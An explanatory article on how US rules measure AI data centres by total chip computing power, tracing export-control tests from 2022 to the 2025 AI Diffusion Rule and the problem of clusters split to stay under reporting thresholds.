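# Defining Data Centres by Total Computing Power, and the Problem of Split Clusters

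## What a data centre rule counts: operations, speed and connections

Some laws on artificial intelligence apply to data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, once their chips reach a certain combined computing power. An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic of machine learning very quickly. Developers train the largest AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips together, so a government that wants to know who could train such a model can start by looking for the hardware. It can list chip models by name, or it can add up the computing power of all the chips on a site or network and apply its rule above a set total. The United States has been moving towards the second method since 2022, and a US rule of November 2026 counts the chips in several data centres together if their networks let them operate together.

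Any such sum needs a unit, and the units in this field are easy to mix up.

### Work and speed

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. A count of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the computing that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the speedometer reading. People often confuse the two measures. A participant in the online discussion under *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs* complains that readers often take a figure for training work as a speed. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends "operations" for legal texts and "FLOP", without the s, for quantities.

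Operations and speed each have their own kind of threshold. A model threshold is the total number of training operations (FLOP) above which a rule covers a model. The US executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job, and a cluster threshold is the computing power above which its operator must report, register or license it. The US order set one at 10^20 operations per second.

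The total number of operations a cluster performs is its sustained speed multiplied by time. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that never has to wait, while sustained speed is what the chip delivers over weeks of real work. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s that runs at 40% of peak performs 4 × 10^19 operations each second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 each day. At that rate, it reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

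The 40% is an assumption and may be too high. Engineers call this share model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, which MaxText's *Performance metrics* defines as the model's operations per second divided by the hardware's peak. The Information reported in 2026 that Elon Musk's company xAI, with around 500,000 Nvidia chips, was getting about 11%. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on large AI systems, puts a Microsoft AI training run on 8,192 chips at 20%, and estimates that failures, restarts and repeated work also took up about 38 of its 510 hours. The cluster in the example would need 58 days at 20% and 105 days at 11%.

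Regulators could in principle measure sustained speed. Ahn, Migdal and colleagues (2026), at Nvidia, estimate utilisation from two counters on the chip, without access to the customer's software. Across 608 production training jobs, their estimates correlated at 0.78 with the software's figures. But sustained speed changes with every job, while an official can read peak speed off a datasheet before anyone switches the machine on. Cluster thresholds use peak speed, so they measure the most a site could do.

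A developer can cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other. A cluster a tenth as fast reaches the same 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, so a developer can cross a model threshold on hardware far below the cluster threshold. Conversely, a cluster above its threshold may spend all its time answering users' questions and train nothing. Model thresholds also require a decision about what counts as training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates cover only the final run of the main training phase, whereas the AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to calculate the total, one from the model's design and the amount of data, and the other from the hardware and the time it ran. The hardware method needs a utilisation figure,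 so any error in the 40% carries over to the total.

### Why a speed means little without a number format

A chip has several peak speeds, one for each number format. The format sets how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses to store each number. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, using fewer bits makes the chip faster but typically causes more calculation errors. AI training tolerates a good deal of error. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in training between 2019 and 2025 from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit.

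The H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, is the usual yardstick. Nvidia's specification page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures assume sparsity, and the chip runs at half the speed without it, according to a footnote in a datasheet from NVIDIA (2024). Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. The ordinary, "dense" speeds are therefore 989.5 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, in line with Lockwood's figures.

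Suppose a rule sets its threshold at 10^20 operations per second but doesn't specify the number format. Reaching it would take about 101,000 H100s at the dense 16-bit speed, about 50,500 at the dense 8-bit speed, or about 25,300 at the starred 8-bit speed. The smallest cluster the rule covers could therefore differ fourfold depending on which speed is used.

US export law deals with this by multiplying speed by the number of bits. The product is total processing performance, or TPP. Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023),

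TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. One such computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the industry counts it as two operations, which explains the 2. Datasheet speeds usually include that doubling already, so the working formula is the datasheet speed in trillions times the bit length. Only dense speeds count, and if a chip's formats give different results, the highest one applies. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, for instance, with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

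For the H100 the sum is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The 8-bit speed gives the same answer, because half the bits and twice the speed cancel out:

| Format | H100 dense peak, trillion operations per second | TPP | H100s needed for 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 | about 1,490,000 |
| 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 50,500 |

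The 64-bit row shows why the rule takes the highest value. Scientific computing often needs 64-bit numbers and AI training does not, so a rating based on that row would badly understate the chip's computing power.

On newer chips, speed and bit length do not cancel out exactly. According to IFP, Nvidia's B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is one and a half times as high at 4 bits. That higher figure is the chip's legal rating. But in December 2025 IFP knew of no leading company that used the extra 4-bit speed to train large models. That will probably change. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* describes tests of 4-bit training on models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025)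 reports that past formats took three to four years to spread.

Analysts outside government mostly use a different unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as the number of H100s needed to supply it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates this in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. It takes about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to match one H100 (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Epoch AI says that using TPP instead of 8-bit speed rarely makes much difference. The B300 is an exception, because its H100-equivalent figure is 50% higher when measured by TPP.

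Both units measure a chip's theoretical performance. Epoch AI warns that real performance depends heavily on software, memory and networking. IFP makes the same point about Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has roughly three quarters of the H100's theoretical speed but runs on software that IFP calls prone to malfunction. A rule built on TPP would still count the Huawei chip at its full theoretical speed. For most regulatory purposes, that inaccuracy seems acceptable because the figure itself isn't open to dispute.

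### From the chip to the campus

Once each chip has a rating, the total for a whole site is simple to calculate. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips in a group, and US export licence applicants already have to calculate it for each item they ship, according to the regulations as posted on CustomsMobile in August 2026. A hundred thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 1.58 billion. Deciding which chips belong in the group is harder, and it depends on how operators wire them together.

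A server built with Nvidia's H100 usually holds four or eight of the chips, joined by Nvidia's own link, NVLink, which moves up to 900 gigabytes per second for each chip. Fast supercomputer networks such as InfiniBand then connect the servers. The boundary between these levels moves as hardware changes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, uses NVLink to join 72 chips across a whole rack, with a combined bandwidth of 130 terabytes per second. Many servers or racks on a fast network make a cluster. A data centre is the building or campus around it, and can hold several clusters that share only a site and a power supply.

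The terms "node" and "cluster" are both used loosely. Engineers often call a single server a node. In work on dispersed training, a node is a self-contained group of chips, possibly thousands, within a larger network, and this is the sense that matters for split clusters. Epoch AI counts chips on one continuous campus as a cluster even if no fast network joins them, and reserves "AI supercomputer" for clusters that have one. For a single site, these differences hardly matter. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and 200,000 times the H100's dense 16-bit speed is 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which matches the 2.0 × 10^20 that Pilz and colleagues give. They also count only chips on one contiguous campus, so a system split across two towns would appear in their data as two smaller ones.

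### Why large training runs have stayed on fast networks

The most common way to spread training over many chips is data-parallel training, in which several copies of the model train on different data at the same time. Each copy of a large model is split across a group of chips because it does not fit on one. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Each group calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the model's errors on that group's data. The groups then exchange these updates, average them and apply the average to every copy, which keeps the copies identical. That completes one step, and a long run has many thousands of steps.

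The delay comes from exchanging updates. In this example, a group sends a two-byte update for each parameter, or about 200 gigabytes, at every step. This takes roughly a fifth of a second at 900 gigabytes per second. Over an ordinary leased line of 10 gigabits per second it takes 160 seconds, and the chips are idle for most of that time. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers take about six hours on the fast link and 185 days on the slow one. These figures are only rough, because real systems spread the traffic over many links and overlap it with computation. But the size of the gap explains why developers have kept their largest runs inside one building or campus, and why early rules could treat a cluster as a single place.

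The habit of training a model at a single site is weakening. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training runs over several sites because no single site may get enough electricity. Low-communication training makes slower connections between sites usable, because separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely and in compressed form.

The drafter of a rule then has to decide which hardware to add together. The sum could cover one building, one campus, everything on a fast network or everything that works on the same job, and each choice gives a different total for the same chips. The drafter also has to consider what happens when an operator divides the hardware. Heim argues that training compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it generally ends up with a less capable model. This argument holds for a model threshold, provided someone counts the whole run, but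 it is much weaker for a cluster threshold because an operator can divide the hardware without reducing the work. Two clusters of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s each would both fall below a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, but with a good enough connection and the same 40% utilisation, they would together still reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

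## 2022 to 2023: from limits on particular chips to measured performance

A chip maker can stay under a threshold by redesigning its product, much as an operator can by dividing a cluster. US officials met the redesign problem first. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set a test for AI chips going to China. A month later Nvidia confirmed that it was offering a version of its A100 chip that fell just outside the test. The bureau rewrote the test in October 2023 and adopted total processing performance (TPP), which later rules add up across whole clusters.

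### A test that fitted one chip

In the summer of 2022, the newest restrictions applied to particular products. In September, AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, said it could no longer sell its MI250 chip to China but believed its MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. Nvidia had about $400 million of quarterly sales at stake. A list of products goes out of date as soon as a maker releases a new one, so the October rule described chips by their performance.

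The 2022 rule, as published in the Federal Register, applied only to chips that met two conditions. A chip had to have a processing performance of 4,800 or more, calculated much as TPP is today. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all its connections in both directions except those to its working memory. Chips "programmable to have" that rate also met the second condition, so a maker could not avoid the rule by slowing the links in software that a customer could change back.

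The rule didn't name Nvidia's A100, but its limits closely matched the chip's specifications. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4% over the rule's performance limit. The chip's links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rule's limit for link speed.

Considering bandwidth made sense because large training runs depend on fast exchange between chips. Requiring both conditions at once was a mistake, because a maker could escape the rule by lowering either figure and would naturally choose the one its customers would miss least. Nvidia chose bandwidth, and ran the links on its A800 at 400 gigabytes per second. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described the A800 as the first reported attempt by a US company to make an advanced chip for China under the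 new rules. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the chip's other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly so, and raised the possibility that Nvidia had left itself room to sell a 500-gigabyte version the following year. A company spokesperson, quoted in FX Empire's *Nvidia Offers New Advanced Chip for China That Meets U.S. Export Controls*, said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

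The cut probably made little difference to buyers. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange of updates moves 200 gigabytes, which takes about a third of a second at 600 gigabytes per second and half a second at 400. If a whole training step lasts ten seconds, the slower link lengthens it by less than 2%. The delay grows when several chips share one copy of a model, because they then exchange data many times within a step, but the A800 did arithmetic as fast as the A100.

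Nvidia modified the newer H100 in the same way and called the Chinese version the H800. Fortune (2023) described the strategy as tweaking the chips and relabelling them. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) wrote that both products fell just outside the 2022 rule. In the preamble to its next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) likewise wrote that some chips outside the original limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside them.

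### Performance density

The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and removed the bandwidth condition. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips, so the rule covered the A800 and the H800. (The bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new control text includes one, 150 gigabytes per second, only in an entry for less powerful chips.)

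A limit on TPP alone would have invited a different redesign. A maker could sell several small chips, each below 4,800, in place of one large chip above it, and a buyer who connected enough of them would have the same total. Performance density was the bureau's answer:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips.

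The A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Suppose a maker cut the design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but also a third of the area, so its density would still be about 6.0. The 2023 rule applies its strictest controls to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three would need licences.

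The full test for data-centre chips has several bands:

| TPP of the chip | Outside this control | Lighter control | Strictest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | density below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | any density |

Under the lighter control, an exporter could ship to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for an objection. Chips that a maker neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt from the whole test up to a TPP of 4,800. This exemption depends partly on how a company markets its product, not only on measured performance. The bureau asked the public to help define such chips more precisely.

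Limits on performance density rule out dividing a chip only when each piece has a TPP of at least 1,600. If an A100 were divided into four pieces instead of three, each would have a TPP of 1,248, so its density would not matter. The buyer would then have more chips to connect, power and keep working. Matching one H100 on paper would take about ten chips with a TPP just under 1,600.

The other way to stay under the limits is to make a large chip that does less arithmetic than its size allows. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density under 3.2, nearly as much as the H100's 814. Nvidia did this with the H20, its next chip for China. The H20 performs 148 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368. If its die is the same size as the H100's, its density is about 2.9. Both figures are just within the permitted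 range in the table.

So the 2023 rule also led to a redesign, as any published limit probably will, but this time complying required a large cut in processing performance. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing performance, whereas the H20 has about 15% of the H100's. By that standard the revised rule worked, at least for the kind of performance it measures.

### A supercomputer in a fixed volume

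The chip test applies to one chip at a time, but US rules already had ways of rating a whole computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older unit, millions of theoretical operations per second, with Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The formula adds up performance across a computer's chips. But it rates the computer as a product for export, and operators usually assemble a data centre on site from many shipments.

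The October 2022 rule came closer to rating a site. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second. The definition gives the example of a 6,400-square-foot floor with racks 6.5 feet high, which is room for 400 racks measuring four feet by four. The volume can include gaps between racks and adjacent floors. An exporter needed a licence to ship chips and certain computer equipment that it knew would go into such a machine in China.

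This is an early test of total computing power in one place. It applies regardless of who made the chips, and it adds up weak chips along with strong ones. An H100 can perform at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them reach the limit. That is fewer than four chips per rack in the illustration, and almost all AI data centres are denser than that. By October 2023 the bureau was asking the public whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly count as supercomputers.

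For AI, though, the definition measures the wrong arithmetic. It counts speed only at 64 and 32 bits, but most training now uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A chip built solely for these shorter formats would add nothing to either total, however useful it was for training. A maker can also cut a chip's 64-bit speed without hurting AI customers, which is the same problem as with the A800 but involves a different specification.

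The fixed volume is the more serious gap for split clusters, because the definition offers no way to add together two halls in different towns that are each under 100 petaflops. The bureau confirmed this when a commenter asked what "closely coupled" computing cores meant. It said it had in mind thousands of cores working in parallel at the same location over a fast network, and did not mean to cover computers joined over long distances through the internet. It also said that this description of a typical supercomputer adds no requirement to the definition. The legal test therefore specifies a volume and a speed but no type of network, and it makes no provision for intermediate cases such as two buildings joined by a private high-capacity line.

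Another weakness of volume is that it describes a site on a given day. One commenter pointed out that an operator could stay under the limit when it bought its equipment and quietly add parts from other suppliers later, and asked for a public list of known supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it would keep adding the organisations behind them to its list of restricted buyers, and that it expected exporters to act on what they learned in the normal course of business. This leaves the checking to sellers, who see their own shipments but rarely the whole data hall. The bureau had expected the supercomputer control to produce only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the chip controls.

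### The case for total performance

A rule based on performance can cover products that don't exist yet. Anyone with a datasheet can work out a new chip's TPP on the day it launches, so officials don't need to amend a list. They do have to revisit the limit as chips improve, but revising one number is easier than tracking every maker's products. The bureau accepted in 2023 that it would need to re-evaluate its figures over time.

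The 2023 control applies the same formula to graphics processors, Google's tensor processors, chips designed for a single purpose and several other kinds, regardless of who makes them. The 2022 test had separate calculations for ordinary digital processors, other digital computing units, analogue units (whose operations counted as 8-bit) and chips that mixed these types. Commenters complained that the rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent meaning for it. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and settled on the multiply-accumulate computation, the basic step of machine learning on almost any digital hardware.

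The most important argument for measuring a data centre by its total computing power is that a total counts many weak chips as well as a few strong ones. Each H20 passes a test that looks only at single chips, but 100,000 of them have an aggregate TPP of about 237 million, equal to about 15,000 H100s.

Adding up chips' performance also removes the need to limit performance density. If a maker cuts one chip into four, the total stays the same, so nobody has to measure chip area. A rule that tests each chip separately needs a density limit to catch such splitting. So does a rule that totals only chips above a minimum rating, because a maker can then design chips that fall just below the minimum. A drafter who wants the benefit of a total should set that minimum low and accept more paperwork for small chips.

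The chip test is still useful because an export official can apply it to a crate at the border, before anyone knows where the chips will end up. A test based on total computing power requires someone to know what a site contains and which sites belong together. In 2023 the bureau asked for comments on a way to regulate connections again without counting sites. It would exempt products that hold a group of up to, for example, 256 AI chips, provided that the hardware limited the group's traffic with the outside world to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips inside might identify each other by cryptographic signatures. At one gigabyte per second, the 200-gigabyte exchange in the earlier example would take 200 seconds, so a buyer could run small or medium jobs but would struggle to join many groups for a large one. The protection would weaken as developers learned to train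 with less communication.

### What the total gets wrong

TPP measures peak speed, but sustained speeds vary widely. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its chips' peak speed when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, and less well-tuned work can fall to between 10% and 20%. Of two sites with the same aggregate TPP, one may therefore complete three or four times as much work as the other. Better software also narrows the gap between peak and sustained speed. A site that raises its utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles its output without changing its legal rating. TPP is tolerable for a threshold meant to show the most a site could do, but it would be a poor basis for estimating what a site has actually trained.

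Low-precision formats are a smaller problem than critics of operation counts suggest, because TPP adjusts for bit length. Some chips' ratings are still inflated. For example, the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's B300 raises its rating by half, so an operator reaches a given total with a third fewer chips. The bureau could correct this by naming the formats that count, but it would then have to keep the list up to date.

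A harder objection is that TPP leaves out memory, and the H20 is the best example. Its TPP is about 15% of the H100's, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and faster memory (4 terabytes per second against 3.35). When a language model answers a question, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 35 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read that about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 is faster for a single user. When a chip serves many users at once, each read of the parameters serves all of them, so arithmetic becomes the limit again and the H100 is much faster. Even so, a sum of TPP understates what a hall full of H20s can do for users.

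The US government acted on this in April 2025, when it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its chip-to-chip bandwidth. That summer, officials agreed to license sales. By 2026, US rules reserved lighter treatment for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A rule for clusters could include a similar memory limit. TPP remains the better single measure for training, where arithmetic matters more, but a rule that also covers running models needs a second measure.

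The second number, DRAM bandwidth, is a useful measure only for chips built like a GPU, with their main memory in separate DRAM chips beside the processor. Groq, a US company, designed a processor that keeps the model's data in memory on the chip itself, so its DRAM bandwidth is zero even though it can move data at around 150 terabytes per second. A limit on DRAM bandwidth would not cover it. The design is commercially important, since Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

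Cerebras, another US company, makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, so data that would normally pass between dozens of chips stays on the wafer. The 2022 test counted only data travelling to and from other chips, so a wafer with enormous processing performance could have escaped it by having modest outside connections. The 2023 test does not have this gap, because a wafer's TPP is far above 4,800. For both Groq and Cerebras, the measure of data movement fails. TPP rates their processors like any others, but it does not measure how much of that rated performance each design turns into useful work.

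Some critics go further and argue that an operation is no longer the same thing on different hardware. FuriosaAI, for example, builds its chip around tensor contractions, a more general form of the matrix multiplication that GPUs perform. The chip can do more arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. But a tensor contraction still consists of multiplications and additions, which the US formula counts. Fetching less data helps a chip get closer to its peak performance, so this is the same objection about utilisation.

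### Separate tracking by architecture

In 2026, two researchers made a more radical proposal: to replace the single measure for all AI hardware with a separate model of growth for each type of architecture. Each model would track the obstacles to that type at three levels: the design of the chip, the tools and factories that produce it, and the software and networks around it once it is installed. For GPUs, the main obstacle at present is low utilisation. For Groq's design, it is partly the cost and bulk of on-chip memory, and for Cerebras's, it is partly how many wafer-sized processors the manufacturer TSMC can produce. The researchers warn that developers could train capable systems on unusual hardware while staying under thresholds written for GPUs.

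This seems a sensible way to forecast computing power. It is at an early stage, and the detailed method is yet to come. The researchers expect GPU-based designs to remain dominant until about 2028. They present it as a monitoring tool, and a rule that used it as its legal measure would lose a good deal.

Separate measures for different classes of chip would give no single total for a mixed cluster. An operator with 50,000 GPUs and 200 wafer-sized processors has one aggregate TPP. Under separate measures it would have two figures with no agreed way to combine them, and it could stay below both thresholds by mixing its hardware. Officials would also have to decide which class a new chip belonged to before they could rate it, and makers would have an incentive to design products for the most lenient class. The A800 resulted from a rule that let Nvidia choose which figure to lower, and letting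 makers choose a class would create a larger loophole of the same kind.

Exporters and operators would lose a figure they can check themselves. They can calculate TPP from a public datasheet in a minute, but modelling how well an architecture performs in practice involves judgement, and companies could dispute every assumption. The separate calculations of 2022 already confused people who only had to rate a chip's peak performance.

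Tracking by architecture would be more useful as a check on the threshold. If the H20 proves far more capable at some task than its TPP implies, or a new design delivers twice the usual share of its peak performance, the bureau would have reason to add a condition or lower a limit at its next review. Until then, the legal total can stay in TPP.

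## 2023 to early 2025: the first rules for whole clusters

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the US government tried adding up chips by building, then by network, then by country and owner. Each method left a different way to split a cluster and stay under the limit.

### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its location and total computing power. The Commerce Department was supposed to write a technical definition. Until it did, an interim definition (Federal Register, 2023) covered a cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by data centre networking of over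 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a total theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The order gives no reasons for its conditions, though most are easy to guess. It probably required a single data centre because developers in 2023 still trained their largest models on one site, and because officials would have only one address to visit. But this requirement excluded any pair of data centres, however good the connection between them. The order also didn't define "datacenter", so even a company with four halls on one campus could have argued that they were four data centres.

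The network condition separates a machine for training large models from a building full of unrelated servers. A cloud company may keep 100,000 chips in one building and rent them out in small lots, but without fast links between the lots, nobody can train one model on all of them. The order counted machines that were "transitively connected" by fast links. If server A had a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belonged to the cluster even without a direct link between A and C.

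Because the condition was "over 100" Gbit/s, the definition excluded clusters on slower networks and those running at exactly 100 Gbit/s, a standard speed for network equipment. At that speed, the 200-gigabyte exchange in the earlier example takes 16 seconds, which is slow but tolerable for a developer who can overlap much of the transfer with computation. It is also unclear whether the threshold applied to each cable, chip or server, which matters because a server with eight 100-gigabit ports can send 800 Gbit/s in all.

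The third condition set the size at 10^20 operations per second. It covered both whole-number (integer) and floating-point operations, so a cluster could not have escaped the rule by switching to an integer format. But it didn't specify how many bits each operation used, so the threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s if read as 16-bit operations, or 50,500 if read as 8-bit.

A "theoretical maximum" presumably means the peak in the fastest format, which favours the 8-bit figure, and counting sparsity would halve that figure again. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, so the two readings differ by more than a billion dollars' worth of chips. On either reading, the threshold was high for its time. Harithas reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, whose combined 16-bit peak of 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second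 was less than a tenth of the threshold.

The words "for training AI" were also unclear. An operator that used its cluster only to answer users' questions could have claimed that it had no capacity for training, although the same chips can also train models.

The order used this cluster test a second time, for cloud customers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. In the interim, a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the test. The location condition could therefore switch off the model threshold. A foreign customer could have spent 3 × 10^26 operations on two linked data centres, each below 10^20 FLOP/s, and the provider would have had nothing to report. (A customer could also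 divide the work among several accounts or providers, a practice known as compute structuring.)

Lawyers noticed early that developers might train frontier models without triggering the cluster rules. Harned warned of this in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, citing research on distributed training, including Google's DiPaCo. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same network speed and computing threshold but did not require a single data centre.

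### The 2024 reporting proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing reporting rule to carry out the order. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. It apparently did not cover subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

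These people and companies would have had to email the bureau each quarter about any training run of more than 10^26 operations, or any large enough cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. After reporting once, a company with nothing more to declare would have had to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and estimated that complying would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

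| Condition | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | a single data centre | none |
| Network speed | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum, operations per second | 10^20 | over 10^20 |
| Sparsity | not mentioned | excluded |
| Multiply-accumulate computation | not mentioned | counts as two operations |

Later accounts give the network speed as either 100 Gbit/s, the figure in the order, or 300 Gbit/s, the figure in the proposal. The two are easy to confuse because the bureau wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions, but then listed different ones for comment.

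The bureau did not explain the higher speed. Links of 200 Gbit/s were common in clusters of A100s, and links of 400 Gbit/s in clusters of H100s. If the figure applies to each link, the change would have excluded many older clusters and kept the newer ones. Excluding sparsity clearly improved the rule by removing the reading under which 25,300 H100s were enough. The bureau still did not specify whether to use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

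The most important change for split clusters was that the bureau no longer required a cluster to be in a single data centre. Its introduction to the rule refers to "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, which would make two campuses joined by a fast enough line one cluster. The draft regulation says "data center networking", however, and an operator could have argued that a line between two towns was not that. The higher speed threshold also worked against the change, because it tripled the bandwidth that an operator could run between two sites without having them count as one cluster. At 300 Gbit/s, the 200-gigabyte exchange takes a little over five seconds.

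The draft's list of topics for the bureau's questions also left out the location and computing power of each cluster, which the order had required companies to report. The listed topics all concerned models: training activities, protection of the finished model, safety tests and other risks. The bureau could have added questions about clusters, but under the draft as written, a company that owned a huge cluster and trained nothing on it might have had little to report.

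The bureau asked for comments on the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and the storage of such sensitive information. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, questioned the use of computing thresholds. That objection is stronger for models than for clusters, because the government wanted to know a cluster's computing power itself, while the number of operations used to train a model is only a stand-in for what the model can do. The bureau accepted this limit of the training measure a few months later, when it called the measure a "reasonable proxy" and said that better ones might appear.

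### The AI Diffusion Rule: totals by country and owner

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and limited the aggregate TPP that countries and customers could receive. These limits applied however the chips were divided among data halls, so the rule did not need to define a cluster.

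Companies based in the United States and 18 allies could buy freely within that group once they had certified how they would use the chips. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal. Everyone else, a group in which Harithas finds India, Israel and Switzerland alongside Yemen, faced numerical limits. Dividing each by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives a number of chips:

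| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's exemption, per calendar year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| One country with government security assurances | up to 1,580 million | about 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | about 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

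The country total was almost equal to the order's cluster threshold. Dividing 790 million TPP by 8 bits gives 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second. A whole country could therefore receive slightly less computing power through ordinary licences in three years than the order would have allowed in one unreported cluster. The bureau didn't say in the rule whether it intended this.

The bureau planned to add up the TPP of the chips it licensed for each country and publish the running total. It would normally approve applications until the country reached its limit, and refuse them afterwards. Chips installed before 2025 wouldn't count, and chips that failed or that the owner resold elsewhere would stop counting.

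A company could get a much larger allowance by meeting strict security conditions and becoming a "validated end user". The bureau set these allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Each approved company had its own allowance, separate from the country total, and several could operate in the same country. Two such companies could have had 640,000 H100s between them by 2027, and the rule had no provision for combining their totals if they shared a site or a fast network.

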